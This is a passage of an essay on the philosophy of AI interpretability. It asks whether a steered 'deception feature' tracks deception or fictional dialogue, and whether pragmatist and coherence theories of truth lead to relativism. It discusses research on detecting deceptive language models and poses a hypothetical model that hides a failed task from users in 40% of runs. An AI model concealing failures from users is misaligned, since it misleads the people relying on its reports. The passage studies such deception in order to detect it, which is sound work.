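A feature's absence from an SAE trained with a different seed is weak evidence against the feature, because that SAE may simply have used its limited dictionary entries for something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. A researcher who wants to make a stronger claim about a particular feature can test its effects directly, whether or not another SAE finds it.

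## Do pragmatist and coherence standards lead to relativism?

Someone who presents an SAE's features as one valid decomposition admits that a colleague could have a different one. Critics of the pragmatist and coherence theories fear that such admissions end in relativism. To judge this charge, we need to separate four theses that people often run together:

1. **Purpose-dependence:** which questions about a network are worth asking depends on what people want to do with the answers.
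2. **Access-dependence:** what researchers can find out depends on the interventions available to them.
3. **Concept-dependence:** how researchers describe their findings depends on the concepts they have.
4. **Relativism:** whether a description is true depends on the standpoint of the person judging it, and no standpoint is better than another.

To measure a room's temperature, someone has to care about it, have a thermometer and pick a scale. But once she has picked Celsius, she can't choose whether the room is at 20 degrees, and a colleague who measures 68 degrees Fahrenheit agrees with her. A strict realist can therefore accept every thesis on the list except relativism.

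### Deception or fiction?

Researchers sometimes name a feature after what happens when they steer with it. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what part of a network computes. The researchers counted an answer as non-deceptive if the model revealed a secret key and as deceptive otherwise. They then raised or lowered a feature by five times its original strength and called it a deception feature if the answer flipped, collecting 112 in total. An open refusal to share the key counts as deceptive under this rule, so some of the features may track refusal.

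Steering along an irrelevant direction can also flip answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a mean flip rate of 35% for random directions. That figure comes from a different experiment, but it shows why one flip is weak evidence. If an irrelevant feature had a 35% chance of flipping each of five answers, independently, it would have an 88% chance of flipping at least one.

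Suppose a team fits a direction to two kinds of text, one in which a model plays a con artist in a story and one in which it answers factual questions honestly. The team calls the result a "deception feature". Another team says that the direction tracks fictional dialogue. Adding the direction makes the model write false statements, which fits both accounts, because characters in stories often lie. The accounts differ on two kinds of text that the first team left out:

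| What the model does | Score if the direction tracks deception | Score if it tracks fictional dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a con artist in a story | high | high |
| Plays an honest doctor in a story | low | high |
| Hides a failed task from a real user | high | low |
| Answers a factual question honestly | low | low |

If the average scores from top to bottom are 1.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, fiction raises the score by 0.8 and deception raises it by only 0.2. In that case, the fiction team is mostly right about what the direction tracks. To test what the model uses the direction for, the teams could apply causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues do, and compare an algorithm that has a variable for deception with one that has a variable for fiction.

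This kind of mixture is realistic. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compares a direction for deception that a model was told to perform with one for deception it produced unprompted. The two became more similar when the researchers removed the direction that separated the instructed setting from the unprompted one, which suggests that each had partly encoded its setting.

The row about the real user is the hardest to fill, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, so whether a false statement counts as deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals. A model playing a liar may not intend to mislead anyone. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, in which case its false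 answer may be sincere.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, habit is the likelier explanation. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by varying its prompt. Suppose a model hides a failed task from users in 40% of runs. If the rate drops to 5% when the user already has the error log, the model seems to be responding to what the user can be made to believe, but if it stays at 40%, habit is more likely. Smith and colleagues recommend such comparisons but warn that, for current models, the question of which explanation is right may in the worst case have no determinate answer.

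Part of the dispute may also be verbal. If one team counts acting as a form of deception and the other doesn't, they can accept every result and still prefer different labels.

Now change the results. Suppose that dishonest characters score high and honest ones score low, so the fiction team relabels the direction "dishonest characters". Suppose also that nobody could construct a clear case in which this model deceives a real person. The two labels then fit every possible test. The theories of truth give different verdicts on the two versions of the case:

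| View | Honest characters score as high as dishonest ones | No possible test separates the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The fiction team was right all along | Neither label excludes the other, unless facts outside the network favour one |
| Peirce | The fiction team is right, because inquiry would reach that verdict | The labels mean the same when applied to this network |
| James | The fiction label is true so far, and the deception label has stopped working | Both are true for as long as both work |
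| Coherence with a team's actual beliefs | The fiction label is true for any team that accepts the result | Each label is true in its own team's system |
| Chang | The fiction label is true to a greater extent | Both are true to the extent that successful activities rely on them |

### How far each view goes

Peirce can accept everything on the list except relativism. He expected investigators who start with opposite opinions to end up agreeing. His example was the speed of light, which some people had measured by watching the moons of Jupiter and others by using apparatus on Earth. Their results differed at first but converged as the methods improved. Nothing guarantees that every inquiry will converge, and Peirce came to treat convergence as a hope. If investigators could never agree about our direction, he would have to say that the question has no true answer, which is different from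 saying that it has two true answers.

James is closer to relativism, because a label can work for one team and not for another. A company that screens chats for lies might do well with the deception label, while a publisher that sorts manuscripts does well with the fiction label. James would be a relativist if he didn't also require an idea to work in the long run and on the whole. That requirement excludes many such cases, because each label must eventually fit the other's examples too.

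Dewey makes warrant depend on an inquiry, but this doesn't make truth relative. Two detectives with different evidence can each have good reason to suspect a different person, even though only one of the suspects did it. Dewey avoided the word "true", so he would have to say that further inquiry would overturn one of their conclusions.

A coherence theory leads to relativism most directly if it defines truth as coherence with whatever a community believes. Our two teams could then hold incompatible beliefs that are each true within their own system. A coherentist can avoid this by defining truth as coherence with the beliefs that inquiry would reach in the limit, which is close to Peirce's view.

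According to an ancient objection, relativism refutes itself. If it is true from every standpoint, at least one truth is not relative. If it is true only from the relativist's own standpoint, she has given others no reason to accept it. She can consistently choose the second option, though it leaves her little to say to her opponents. She can also limit her claim to one subject. The claim that labels for features are true only relative to a research team is not itself a label for a feature, so it doesn't apply to itself, and the objection doesn't refute it.

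### Can incompatible practices each hold truths?

Chang holds that incommensurable systems of practice can each contain truths. Two systems are incommensurable if they have no common measure, for example because the key terms of one have no exact equivalents in the other. In *Is Water H2O?* (2012) he argued that phlogiston chemistry was successful enough to deserve a place alongside oxygen chemistry. Kitcher thinks no correct description of the world includes phlogiston. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated calx, the powder that remains when a metal burns, in what we now call hydrogen. He expected the calx to absorb phlogiston from the gas and turn back into metal. Metal did appear, which an oxygen chemist would explain by saying that the calx had lost oxygen.

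Critics object that pragmatist and coherence standards let contradictory claims both be true, which looks like relativism. Chang insists that wishful thinking can't produce coherence, so on his view not every claim counts as true, but two incompatible claims still might.

If "phlogiston" and "oxygen" belong to systems so different that claims using them don't contradict each other, a realist can look for what both claims got right, such as that something passes between the calx and the gas. If the claims do contradict each other, Chang has to explain how both can be true. Our two teams share a language and a network, so they can't appeal to incommensurability. But Chang's 2022 definition could still make both their labels true to some extent, as it did with the two beliefs about the chatbot monitor.

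In her perspectival realism, Michela Massimi tries to allow for several perspectives without this problem. In her view, scientists make claims from a particular historical and cultural perspective, but the claims are about a world that does not depend on it. In 2018 she argued that each perspective has standards for its own claims, and that people in other perspectives can assess whether the claims meet them. For example, the deception team could state what rate of false alarms it will tolerate, and auditors who only read transcripts could check whether the rate stays within that limit on new conversations. The check works only if the perspectives overlap enough for both groups to recognise a false alarm.

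Hilary Putnam called a related idea conceptual relativity. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), he imagined a world with three individuals and asked how many objects it contains. The obvious answer is three, but some logicians also count every combination of individuals as an object, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7. Putnam thought both answers were right and that it made no sense to ask which was the real one.

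A realist can reply that the two sides use "object" in different senses, and that each can state the other's answer in its own terms. On that reading, Putnam's example supports only concept-dependence. Putnam agreed that once we choose a way of counting, we do not also choose the answer. Our teams would disagree in this harmless way if one counted "lying in a story" as a single feature and the other counted "lying" and "story" as two, but neither choice would change how the honest doctor scores relative to the con artist.

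### Concepts we may not share

Relativism would be harder to resist if two groups' concepts differed so much that neither could translate the other's claims. Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we can't make sense of this possibility. To treat sounds or marks as expressing beliefs, we have to work out what they mean, and we can do that only by assuming that the speakers are right about most ordinary things. So any evidence that a group has a system of concepts is also evidence that we can translate much of it. We can still find smaller differences between groups that mostly agree.

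Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that humans may never be able to understand some concepts. People whose minds never developed past the age of nine could not understand Maxwell's equations, but the equations would still be true. Humans might likewise be unable to understand truths that some other mind could.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) raise a milder version of this worry about neural networks in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a network's concept of sentiment is not ours. They recommend new words for machine concepts, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M. They think a new name for what OpenAI's 2017 "sentiment neuron" represents would remind researchers that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment.

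They take this premise for granted, but some of their examples support it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and the general idea behind the move is still unclear. Other researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This is evidence against the idea that machine concepts are wholly untranslatable, but it is limited because the researchers had looked specifically for concepts that people could learn.

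Davidson's method of interpretation also risks bias, because someone who assumes that a network mostly agrees with her will tend to find her own concepts in it. Hewitt and colleagues want new words partly to reduce this bias.

One could object that longer descriptions in existing words would work as well as new words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such descriptions may be possible, but reply that we couldn't easily use or combine them. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This argument for new words rests on convenience and doesn't require untranslatable concepts.

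If anything, the worry about vocabulary counts against relativism, because a human word can misdescribe a machine concept only if there is a fact about that concept to get wrong. Inventing a new word also does not settle what the word stands for. If our two teams give their direction a neutral name, they avoid a misleading one, but a developer still needs to know whether the direction will respond when the model lies to her.

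### Findings that depend on tools and substrates

Joshi and colleagues base identifiability on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment allows a particular agent to do. For example, an adult can sit on a low wall but a baby can't. On their account, the interactions available to us determine which descriptions of a network belong to the same equivalence class.

The account is more plausible as a claim that our tools limit what we can discover about a network than as a claim that they determine what it contains. This makes it a form of access-dependence. In the account's own example, the iron filing is magnetised whether or not anyone brings a magnet to test it. An analyst with a magnet can find everything her colleagues find without one, and can also explain why they noticed no difference. She is therefore in a better position than they are, which a relativist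 has to deny.

Researchers with different tools can also combine their results. Suppose one team's patching experiments rule out every account except A, B and C, and another team's steering experiments rule out every account except B, C and D. If both teams have interpreted their results correctly, the true account is B or C. This is unusually easy with neural networks because each team can intervene on its own copy. In quantum mechanics, by contrast, no experiment can measure a particle's exact position and exact momentum at once.

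Explanations may also depend on how people build and run a system. In *Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC, 2025), which Groundless lists among its research, Matt Farr and colleagues call the environment that implements a system its substrate. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any program that an ordinary computer can, but understanding how a program works on the grid would not help anyone debug it on a laptop. Farr and colleagues worry that interpretability relies on substrates staying the same. For example, if developers give a model memory outside the network, a probe for its goals may miss goals stored there.

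This is a serious practical problem, but it concerns how widely a finding applies. Water boils at 100 °C only at normal atmospheric pressure, but once we state the pressure, the claim is true even for someone on a mountain. Similarly, "this direction tracks deception in this model when it has no external memory" may be true no matter who considers it. Substrate-dependence would be relativism only if the truth of that fuller claim varied with the researcher's standpoint.

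### Is resistance enough?

Pragmatists and coherentists often answer the charge of relativism by pointing out that the world resists us, as when a patch produces an output that nobody wanted. This resistance rules out some claims, but Guzmán and Hinrichs give a reason to doubt that it rules out enough of them. They discuss what Ian Hacking called the self-vindication of the laboratory sciences. When an experiment doesn't fit a theory, researchers can keep the theory and change the apparatus, the analysis or the thing they are studying until everything agrees. They meet resistance at every step, yet they may end up with a stable theory that describes only what happens in their laboratory.

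Our deception team could do the same after finding that the honest doctor scores high. It could leave stories out of the test set, move to another layer, raise the threshold or widen the definition of "deception" to cover all pretence. It could also steer harder, which would change what it is studying.

Resistance therefore shows that some part of a team's system is wrong, but not which part. It counts against the label only if the team limits its freedom to adjust everything else. The team can do this by making its choices in advance and by letting people with other aims test the label on material the team did not prepare. Guzmán and Hinrichs similarly argue that neuroscience cannot legitimately be called realist if its explanations do not extend beyond the laboratory.

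Within these limits, resistance rules out "anything goes" for claims about the effects of interventions. If two teams make the same swap in identical copies of a network, with the same settings, they will get the same output whatever they believe. A relativist who accepts this is no longer a relativist about a very large class of claims.

If two teams' labels predict the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment on the network can show which label is correct, but that doesn't make relativism true of them. If the teams mean different things by "deception", both can be right, just as a temperature can be both 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If they mean the same thing, facts outside the network, such as how it was trained, may favour one label. If nothing favours either label, there is no answer to which is correct, and a team that insists on its own label claims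 too much.
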